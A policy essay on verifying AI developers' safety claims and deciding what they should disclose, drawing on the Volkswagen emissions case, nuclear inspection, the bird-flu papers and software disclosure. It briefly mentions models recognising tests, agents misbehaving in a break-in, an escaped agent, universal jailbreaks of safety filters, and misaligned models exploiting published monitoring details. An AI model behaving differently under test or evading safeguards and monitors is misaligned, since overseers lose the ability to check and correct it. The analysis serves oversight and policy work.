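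From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road. Regulators saw only passing results for about five years.

In 2013 a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid engineers at West Virginia University less than $100,000 to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens passed in California's laboratory but emitted about 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

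Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulators then tested the updated cars, found that they still polluted too much, and joined federal officials in refusing to approve the next year's models. The company confessed in September 2015. It lost about a third of its market value within days and eventually paid more than €30 billion. Two employees went to prison in the United States.

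The engineers could measure Volkswagen's cars in normal use, so they did not need the company's documents or cooperation. AI regulators could similarly test a released model through ordinary customer accounts, at times the developer cannot predict. If the model behaved worse than in the developer's own tests, the regulators would have a reason to investigate. But they could not assume fraud, because models increasingly recognise tests without anyone designing them to.

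This approach is harder to use for catastrophic risks. Nitrogen oxide emissions have an agreed unit of measurement and a legal limit, but tests of dangerous AI abilities have neither. Testers using ordinary accounts also cannot switch off a model's safety filters. If a model is used only inside the company, outsiders cannot test it without being given access, so detecting concealment depends on that access or on an insider disclosing it.

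| What the company conceals | Audit of documents | Outside evaluation | Whistleblower | Chip and power data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad test result | Yes, if the auditor can search the files | Perhaps, by repeating the test | Yes | No |
| A test that it never ran | Yes, if its framework promised one | It can run the missing test | Yes | No |
| Objections that nobody wrote down | Only through interviews | Only through interviews | Yes | No |
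| An undeclared internal model | Only with full computing records | Only with access to the company's systems | Yes | Perhaps, at a small developer |

### Auditors and who pays them

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) considers who could check whether a developer follows its own framework. The four largest accounting firms have long experience of compliance work and of handling confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation groups such as METR know the models well but had never carried out a compliance review. The paper suggests pairing the two, though this would complicate the contract and make it less clear who is responsible for mistakes.

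The evidence an auditor sees probably matters more than the type of firm. The "minimalist" review described by Homewood and colleagues uses only material such as public documents and organisation charts, and the company discloses only that a review took place. This kind of review would rarely detect concealment, because the company wrote everything the reviewer reads. The most thorough version Homewood and colleagues describe adds internal reports, staff interviews, code and monitoring systems.

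Giving auditors deep access creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest logging every file an auditor opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Auditors could still look for missing results under these precautions, but they might not be able to if the files were redacted beforehand.

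An auditor that depends on a developer for fees also has a reason not to find problems. Homewood and colleagues warn that this pressure may be strongest on small audit firms, because one large client can provide much of their revenue. A well-known auditor has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to find problems.

Some of the best evidence on this conflict comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report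 that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

Illinois bars audit fees that depend on the result, but both its audit law and the White House accord let each developer hire its own auditor. New York already charges large developers for the cost of its regulator, and a state could collect audit fees in the same way. Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, because few firms have the necessary skills.

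Interviews can reveal problems that documents omit. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers. But staff may stay silent because they fear retaliation, hold shares in the company or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. The paper recommends private interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous, and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow.

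### Outside evaluators

METR has probably had deeper access to several developers at once than any other outside group. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read their models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, for its early-2026 study of internal AI agents. The companies also gave up the right to approve the final report, a right that some earlier agreements had included.

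METR acknowledges that it did not design the exercise to hold companies firmly to account. Any company could withdraw without the public finding out. Participants could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR noted the redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the risk.

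The option to leave silently prevents unravelling, because a company that withdrew would have looked the same as one that METR never approached.

METR needs good relations with the developers to continue this work because they supply it with access and tokens, the units in which companies measure use of their models. METR also tells its staff to base any comments on AI companies only on public information (METR, 2026). This policy makes companies more willing to open their systems to evaluators, but it may prevent an evaluator who learns something worrying from warning the public.

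Even so, evaluators have uncovered important facts. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research examined internal records of the Hugging Face break-in and showed the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved. They called their investigation "brief". OpenAI had invited them in only after the break-in was public, so the case provides little evidence of how often evaluators would find something a company wanted to hide.

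### Inspectors and undeclared training runs

Government inspectors could avoid this dependence on good relations, but SB 53 gives California no routine right to enter a developer's offices or test its models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers, including fines for false or incomplete answers, but has had them for only four months.

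An inspector first has to know which companies to inspect. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers under SB 53. It left out Google and Anthropic, although both sold some of the most capable models available. Companies can keep their computing totals private, so outsiders cannot always tell which ones have crossed the law's computing threshold.

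Large training runs leave physical signs. One of Nvidia's leading chips from 2023 performs roughly 4×10^14 operations a second in real training. To reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 of these chips, which would draw around 45 megawatts with their servers and cooling. Chip sales, building permits, grid connections and satellite photographs of cooling equipment can all reveal a site of that size.

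These signs show how much computing power a company has, but not how the company uses it. At a 500-megawatt site, the run in this example would use 9% of the power, and an outsider could not distinguish it from ordinary service to customers. A developer could also spread the work over a year and use only about 8,000 chips. Newer chips need less power for the same work. Physical signs are therefore better for finding an unknown developer than for finding a hidden model at a known one.

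An auditor with access to the company's computing records could do better by checking whether the uses the company reports account for the total. Suppose the records show 10×10^26 operations in a quarter, of which the company attributes 5×10^26 to serving customers and 3×10^26 to models it has declared. The remaining 2×10^26 would be enough to train a frontier model, so the auditor could ask what it was for. The company might answer that it ran hundreds of small experiments, which would take time to verify.

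### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal every form of concealment in the table, including an argument that nobody wrote down. Suppose 20 people know that a company hid a test result, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 33%. Legal protection that raised each person's chance to 5% would raise the overall chance to 64%. If only three people know, the figures are 6% and 14%. A company can therefore protect a secret by telling fewer staff, though telling fewer staff makes the problem harder to fix.

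SB 53 protects risk staff who report a catastrophic danger even when the company has broken no law, while other employees are protected only when they report violations. A worker who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so most of the deterrence would come from lawsuits.

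Critics argue that late amendments removed much of the bill's value. In early September 2025, legislators removed protection for contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to San Francisco Public Press. Developers often use contractors to attack their models to find weaknesses, so some of the people most likely to notice a danger have no protection. Staff at outside evaluation firms are also unprotected.

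Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the Public Press that if too many people qualified, more might use the protection unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. This is a better reason to limit who may receive a report than to exclude contractors, since a contractor who reports to the Attorney General reveals no more than an employee would.

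The text of SB 53 in AGORA protects whistleblowers who reasonably believe a catastrophe could happen, so the Public Press is too harsh when it also lists the law as giving no protection before harm occurs. But the danger must meet the Act's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so an engineer who expects a model to kill 30 people would have to report some other violation to be protected. New York's general whistleblower law has no such threshold and also covers contractors, although the state's AI law adds no whistleblower protection.

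In the EU, signatories to the Code of Practice promise not to punish anyone who reports a severe risk to the authorities. According to Kodama and Chen, employees with contracts under EU law have also had enforceable protection since August 2026, and they can write to the AI Office through an online tool. Many of the people who build frontier models work in California under American contracts, so this will not help them much.

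A federal bill would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September and that it was still pending in November. It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

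*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how much an employee may have to risk. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A reward could offset such losses. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, but 30% of California's maximum fine would be only $300,000.

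### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and he denied leaking its intellectual property. Korbak said he heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but that he received no details and nothing in writing. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he said he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang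 said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT staff to remove it.

OpenAI said all three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's statement, which described a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

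Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, citing the privacy of employment matters, and METR declined to comment. Both accounts could also be partly right, since Korbak may have shared information that he thought METR needed but OpenAI considered confidential. Wang's case seems to concern a different rule.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now say less to evaluators. The three researchers wrote that the dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, though the researchers are in a dispute with their employer and are not neutral witnesses. Evaluators rely on staff to explain which files matter and what they leave out. If staff answer only the exact question asked, evaluators may learn much less, even if the company opens its records.

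SB 53 would probably not protect an employee for talking to METR, because outside evaluators are not on its list of people who may receive a protected report. Korbak's internal warnings might be protected if California law governs his employment and he reasonably believed that the danger was catastrophic. He would then have to show that those warnings contributed to his dismissal.

Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list, at least for information within the scope of an agreed investigation. A developer could also give its staff a written rule before the evaluators arrive, setting out what they may share and whom to ask when unsure, and keep a log of what they hand over. An honest employee could then avoid a breach, and an employer with a real complaint could point to the rule. Because the developer would write the rule, an evaluator should see it in advance and report publicly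 if it is too narrow for the job.

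## How far should openness go in a high-stakes industry?

AI developers could safely publish much more about risks, incidents and safety decisions than the law now requires. Publishing nearly everything by default would probably go too far, because rivals and attackers would gain the most from details of training methods and safeguards. Nuclear power, biology and software have faced similar choices, and none settled on full openness or full secrecy.

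### Who wants more openness, and why

People who argue for openness in AI often mean different things. Some want the technology itself to be open. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the weights, training data and code for its OLMo models, along with copies saved during training, which is about as much as any developer releases. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and many others signed a Mozilla-organised statement arguing that public access to models makes AI safer. But a company could publish a model's weights and still hide its internal arguments about whether to release it.

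Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who risked his shares to stay free to criticise the company, cares more about what companies know and decide. In October 2024 he and the policy analyst Dean Ball, despite having taken opposite sides on SB 1047, proposed in *Time* magazine that developers announce when a model first reaches a major new capability, publish the goals and rules they train it to follow, and publish their reasons for thinking it is safe. They also proposed protecting whistleblowers.

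This is far from radical openness, since companies could keep their weights and code secret. But the first proposal goes beyond SB 53, which requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. OpenAI did roughly what Kokotajlo and Ball wanted when it warned of Astra's possible hacking ability four weeks before confirming it.

Kokotajlo went further in a 2025 essay, arguing that it would be unsafe and unethical to train human-level AI in secret. A company that hid its best model would leave the hardest safety questions to a small group of staff under commercial pressure, while thousands of outside experts would not know there was anything to check. There is some evidence that outsiders find problems a company's own staff miss. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters.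 The testers found several ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. Because the testers had private access, this is a better argument for letting in outsiders than for publishing to everyone.

Openness also limits the power of AI companies. A company with a model far better than any other at hacking or persuasion could influence elections or markets before any government knew the model existed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, a legal fellow argues that the companies building these systems should not also decide what the public can know about them.

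Facts can also calm rivals. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful. The reassurance had limits, since the United States kept building missiles, but it no longer had to plan for a Soviet lead that did not exist.

The best argument for radical openness is probably that any exception will be abused. If a company may withhold whatever it considers sensitive, it will tend to label embarrassing results as sensitive. A rule with no exceptions removes that choice, and officials can enforce it without understanding the technology.

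### The costs of publishing everything

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the best-known case for caution in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was probably good. But openness about source code, scientific methods and perhaps capabilities could make the race between developers closer just as AI became dangerous, so that no developer could take time for safety measures without falling behind.

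Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and needs three months to make its model safe. It can do the work and still release first. If publishing its methods has cut that lead to two months, it will lose the lead by doing the same work. Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it has a significant lead, so a closer race would weaken that promise.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) suggests that even knowing how rivals are doing can be harmful. In its model, each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows the race is close has a strong reason to cut corners. Information had the opposite effect in the missile example. Both effects are possible because information reassures a rival only if it shows that the rival has less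 to fear than it thought.

Publication can also directly help people cause harm. A full report on a test of a model's biological-weapons knowledge might include the correct answers. Descriptions of safeguards can help human attackers and, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a misaligned model. If a company publishes how it monitors its models, that text could end up in the next model's training data.

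Openness also makes imitation easier. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method for its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, university researchers reproduced parts of it on small models within days. This was good for science and competition, but such quick copying would be less welcome if the method produced a dangerous ability and the paper included no way to control it.

### Nuclear power and private criticism

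Two organisations inspect American nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of its inspection reports, notices of unusual events and a colour-coded rating of each reactor, but withholds most details about physical security. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, inspects the same plants roughly every two years and keeps its findings confidential.

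INPO's inspectors include staff from other plants, who know where problems tend to hide. Plant staff can speak fairly freely to them because their remarks will not become public. INPO then compares plants in front of their chief executives at private meetings, and the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Companies accept this because a serious accident at one plant could close them all, which is why Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

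Private criticism did not always work. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. A scathing INPO report helped push out the company's top executives only after the shutdown. The plant needed both a regulator that could close it publicly and a private reviewer that understood its problems.

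Safety improved a great deal under this arrangement. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. Training, equipment and regulation also changed after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much INPO contributed.

The public loses access to safety information when reports are confidential. Campaigners sought reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had voluntarily given to the nuclear regulator, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the regulator keep them secret. The court reasoned partly that companies would stop sharing information voluntarily if the reports became public.

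AI companies could copy the private reviews, but they have less reason to help one another than nuclear utilities did. Most utilities in INPO's early years were local monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing safety advice with another plant. AI developers compete directly, and one company's incident may send customers to its rivals. They do share an interest in preventing a disaster large enough to bring down the whole industry, but they may not take that risk seriously until one occurs.

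### The bird-flu papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. That year two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both groups submitted papers that included the mutations responsible.

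That December, a US biosecurity advisory board unanimously recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Supporters of full publication replied that health officials needed the list of mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted about a year.

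The compromise of giving the details only to approved scientists failed because no system existed for deciding who qualified, sending them the material securely and stopping it from leaking. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and new evidence about the benefits and risks. Fouchier had clarified, for instance, that the ferrets did not die after catching his virus through the air. The board approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both came out in full within three months.

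The dispute came too late for anyone to have much control. The experiments were finished, the researchers had described them at conferences, and several reviewers had read the drafts. An AI regulator would be in the same position if it waited until after a test to consider who may see a dangerous result. Governments could agree in advance on who receives such results and how, for example before a developer starts a new series of biological-weapons tests.

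Biology also offers an example of sharing a conclusion more widely than the method behind it. A warning that a virus needs only a few changes to spread through the air is useful to any government, but only laboratories and flu-monitoring centres need to know which changes. Likewise, the public can learn that a model gives novices substantial help with a pathogen without seeing the questions and answers behind that finding. A warning still carries a risk, because an attacker can learn from it that the goal is achievable.

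### Software and the 90-day deadline

Researchers who found security flaws in software used to face a choice between telling only the manufacturer, which might ignore them, and telling everyone, including criminals. The common compromise is to tell the manufacturer privately and publish after a fixed period, usually 90 days, whether or not a fix is ready.

The threat of publication pushes manufacturers to repair flaws. A 2010 study by Ashish Arora and colleagues found that once a flaw became public, manufacturers were about two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. A deadline also stops a company from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely. Since 2025 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, has also announced each report within about a week of making it, so everyone can see when the deadline period began. The announcement names the manufacturer and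 the product but gives no technical details.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) lists the conditions that make it safe to delay disclosing a flaw. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the manufacturer must be able to repair it before anyone else finds it, and users must have time to install the repair before attackers use it to develop an attack. AI makes all of these conditions less likely to hold, because many people can now use the same models to search for the same flaws. The time needed to turn a repair into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

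They suggest giving defenders early access to new AI models instead. Suppose attackers need 20 days to find and exploit a flaw. Defenders need 20 days to find and repair it, plus another 20 to test the repair and get users to install it, so users are exposed for 20 days. A new model cuts the first 20 days to 10 for whoever has it, but does not speed up testing and installation. If both sides have the model, attackers are ready on day 10 and users are safe on day 30, so the exposure is still 20 days. If only defenders have it, attackers are ready on day 20 and users are still safe on day 30, so the exposure falls to 10 days.

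Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used Claude Mythos Preview in this way to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities while the public had no access to the model. Landolt and colleagues also built a more detailed mathematical version of this contest, in which early access for defenders usually worked best. Its estimates of how capable each side would be came from a panel of language models, so the result is suggestive at most.

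Publishing information does not guarantee that anyone will examine it. OpenSSL is free software that protected much of the web, and in 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been in its code for two years. Anyone could have read the code, but few qualified people had the time or were paid to do it. Published AI risk assessments could be equally neglected unless somebody pays qualified people to review them.

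Disclosure deadlines work better for flaws in AI safeguards than for dangerous AI capabilities. A company can usually repair a filter that fails, and 90 days may be enough. But if a model can design pathogens and its weights are already public, no one can fix the problem, and publishing the details after 90 days would only help attackers.

### What American law can force a company to say

In the United States, the Constitution may limit how much transparency the government can require. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people and companies speak, and the Fifth requires compensation when the government takes private property, which can include trade secrets.

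The main AI case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data law. The law requires a high-level summary covering 12 topics, such as the sources of the data, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that developers gain an advantage from data their rivals lack, and that only competitors would benefit from the summaries because consumers care about how well a model performs. The company, now called SpaceXAI, asked the court to stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

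In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training-data transparency law. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but he said xAI had offered "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The company had not even alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

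xAI's free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. A law regulating commercial speech must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary, which is an easier test to meet than the "strict scrutiny" xAI wanted. Even so, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win this claim, since there was still little evidence on whether the law requires too much.

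The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18. The judges appeared sceptical of the company's case, according to Atkins (2026) in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that they had not published a decision by November 28. The case matters beyond training data, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. If the court applied strict scrutiny and struck down AB 2013, companies could use the same argument against SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Campaigners who support the law told Transformer that this was unlikely.

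A climate ruling from the same court may be the greater threat to frontier AI laws. On November 9 the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it held that the state probably cannot make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish assessments of their financial risks from climate change. The court objected that such assessments call for predictive, subjective and potentially ideological judgments, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). One judge would have blocked all of the emissions reporting as well.

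How much computing a developer uses and when an incident occurred are facts about its own operations. But SB 53 also requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which involve predictions that experts dispute. A company that thinks talk of AI catastrophe is exaggerated could object to having to discuss it. California could reply that the assessment concerns the company's own product rather than the general state of the world. That distinction seems reasonable, but the climate ruling makes the argument less certain to succeed.

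Requirements to report confidentially are easier to defend in court than requirements to speak publicly. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report price information to the state. Courts after *Stolfi* distinguish between requirements to report to the government and requirements to address the public directly, which face strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Legislators therefore have a legal reason, as well as a safety reason, to ask companies to publish facts and submit detailed judgments confidentially. Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal that companies publish their reasons for thinking a model safe would be among the requirements most open to challenge if it became law.

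The *Stolfi* court also rejected the drug companies' claim that disclosure would take their trade secrets without compensation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984, in a case about pesticide data, that trade secrets can be property. But a company that hands over data knowing that the law allows its disclosure has a weak claim to compensation. This distinction may help xAI with its older models, because California passed AB 2013 in 2024 but applied it back to 2022. It would help much less with future models.

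### Telling whether secrecy is self-serving

Cofone and Strandburg offer a way to test a company's reasons for secrecy. They treat the company as an agent whose decisions affect the public but who also has its own interests, much as a manager may put a bonus ahead of the shareholders. The public therefore should not accept the company's reasons at face value, even when they are plausible.

On one view, trade secrecy deserves protection only if disclosure would let competitors copy an innovation so cheaply that the innovator could not recover what it spent. Many companies can recover the money without secrecy, for example through a head start, patents or a contract that already pays for the work. Trade-secret law also normally lets competitors invent the same thing independently or work it out from the product, so most secrets eventually stop being secret. A system that a company uses only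 in private may stay secret indefinitely, which makes unlimited secrecy harder to justify.

They also set strict conditions on the claim that people will exploit whatever they learn. Disclosure creates a serious risk only if the system relies on an imperfect sign of what it is trying to detect, people can change that sign, changing it is easy, and the change alters the system's decision without making them any more deserving. They had loan and job applicants in mind, but the test also works for AI safeguards. A filter that blocks certain phrases meets all four conditions, because an attacker can reword the request. Publishing how often the filter failed helps an attacker much less than publishing the phrases it blocks.

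The test gives mixed results for xAI. An unusual data source could be expensive to find but easy for rivals to copy, so a company might reasonably withhold the source's name. That does not justify withholding whether the data includes personal information, which would be little use to a rival. CAIDP, which supports the law, notes in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. Their efforts make it harder to believe that any summary would be ruinous, but they are not conclusive evidence, because the leading developers' EU summaries have been vague enough to protect most secrets.

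Other arguments for secrecy are easier to judge. A company that withholds how many experts took part in a safety test, or how many hours they spent, cannot plausibly say that a rival would use the figures to copy its model. An unrepaired weakness is a good reason for secrecy, but only until the company repairs it.

Cofone and Strandburg would also make companies justify secrecy when there are signs of trouble. If a hiring system made far more mistakes about one group than another, the company would have to disclose more unless it could justify not doing so. For a frontier developer, the sign might be an escaped agent or an outside test that contradicted the company's own results. This would concentrate scrutiny where it is most needed, but only if someone is looking for the signs.

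### What AI developers should disclose, and to whom

The table shows how these lessons apply to seven kinds of information about a frontier model. "Reviewers" means regulators and approved auditors who must keep the details confidential.

| Information | Benefit | Hazard | Public | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Shows which laws apply and how fast developers are scaling up | Reveals strategy and may alarm rivals | A rounded total at release | Exact figures, including internal use |
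| Training data | Helps trace bias, copied work and leaked test answers | Rivals copy valuable sources; personal data leaks | Main types and sources at release; more after a delay | Full list of sources and filters |
| Training methods | Helps trace unsafe behaviour to its cause | Rivals catch up and the race tightens | The goals and rules the model should follow; methods that caused a safety problem, after a delay | Details relevant to a risk, on request |
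| Dangerous-capability results | Warn defenders and let experts criticise the test | Give attackers ideas or instructions | Conclusions and test conditions, as soon as a model crosses a danger threshold | Questions, answers and transcripts |
| Safeguard details | Let others find weaknesses and copy good designs | Help attackers, and perhaps models, get past them | Type of safeguard and failure rate; weaknesses after repair | Working access and all known weaknesses |
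| Safety decisions | Hold managers to their stated reasons | Staff stop objecting in writing | The decision, the reasons and any conditions | A short record, with dissents |
| Incidents | Let other developers fix the same fault | Copycat attacks; companies look less hard | That it happened, within days; the cause after repair | Full details at once, with updates |

Some material should stay inside the company. Reviewers seldom need their own copy of a model's weights, because they can test the model on the company's computers, and every extra copy is another target for thieves. If a model produces working instructions for a weapon during a test, those should stay inside too, and a reviewer can read them on the premises to confirm the result. Users' private conversations should also stay inside unless one is directly relevant to an incident.

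Training methods are the hardest case for supporters of radical openness. Publishing them would help scientists understand why models misbehave, but most of a method has nothing to do with any particular danger, and a rival could use all of it. But a company gives up little by publishing the goals and rules it trains a model to follow, and Bostrom's worries about a closer race hardly apply to them. Publishing them also lets users tell whether strange behaviour is a fault or something the company intended.

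Until AI developers can build safeguards that still work once published, they have reason to publish failure rates and keep the designs confidential. Cryptographers have long preferred to publish their methods and keep only the key secret, on the view that a safeguard that fails once people understand it was never much good. That is a sound goal for AI, but today's filters have no equivalent of a key, so an attacker who knows exactly how one works can practise against a copy until something gets through.

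Publishing dangerous results as soon as a model crosses a threshold could speed up a race between developers, as *Racing to the Precipice* predicts. But rivals often learn of a breakthrough anyway from staff who change jobs, while the public and most governments do not. An early warning also gives hospitals, banks and software makers time to prepare. The case for early publication is therefore stronger for hacking, where defenders can fix their systems, than for biological weapons, where a new vaccine may take years.

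Delays need firm limits, or companies will use them to hide bad news. The software industry's deadline for disclosing security flaws is a good model. A developer could have 90 days to publish the cause of an incident or a weakness in a safeguard, and would need an outside reviewer's agreement for more time. The public would know from the start that the developer was withholding something and for how long. If the problem can't be fixed, the reviewer could keep the technical details secret but not the existence of the danger.

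Reviewers also have reasons to keep information secret. A regulator may not want to admit that it missed a problem, and a government may want to keep a powerful hacking model to itself. Each extension of secrecy should therefore expire unless an official justifies renewing it.
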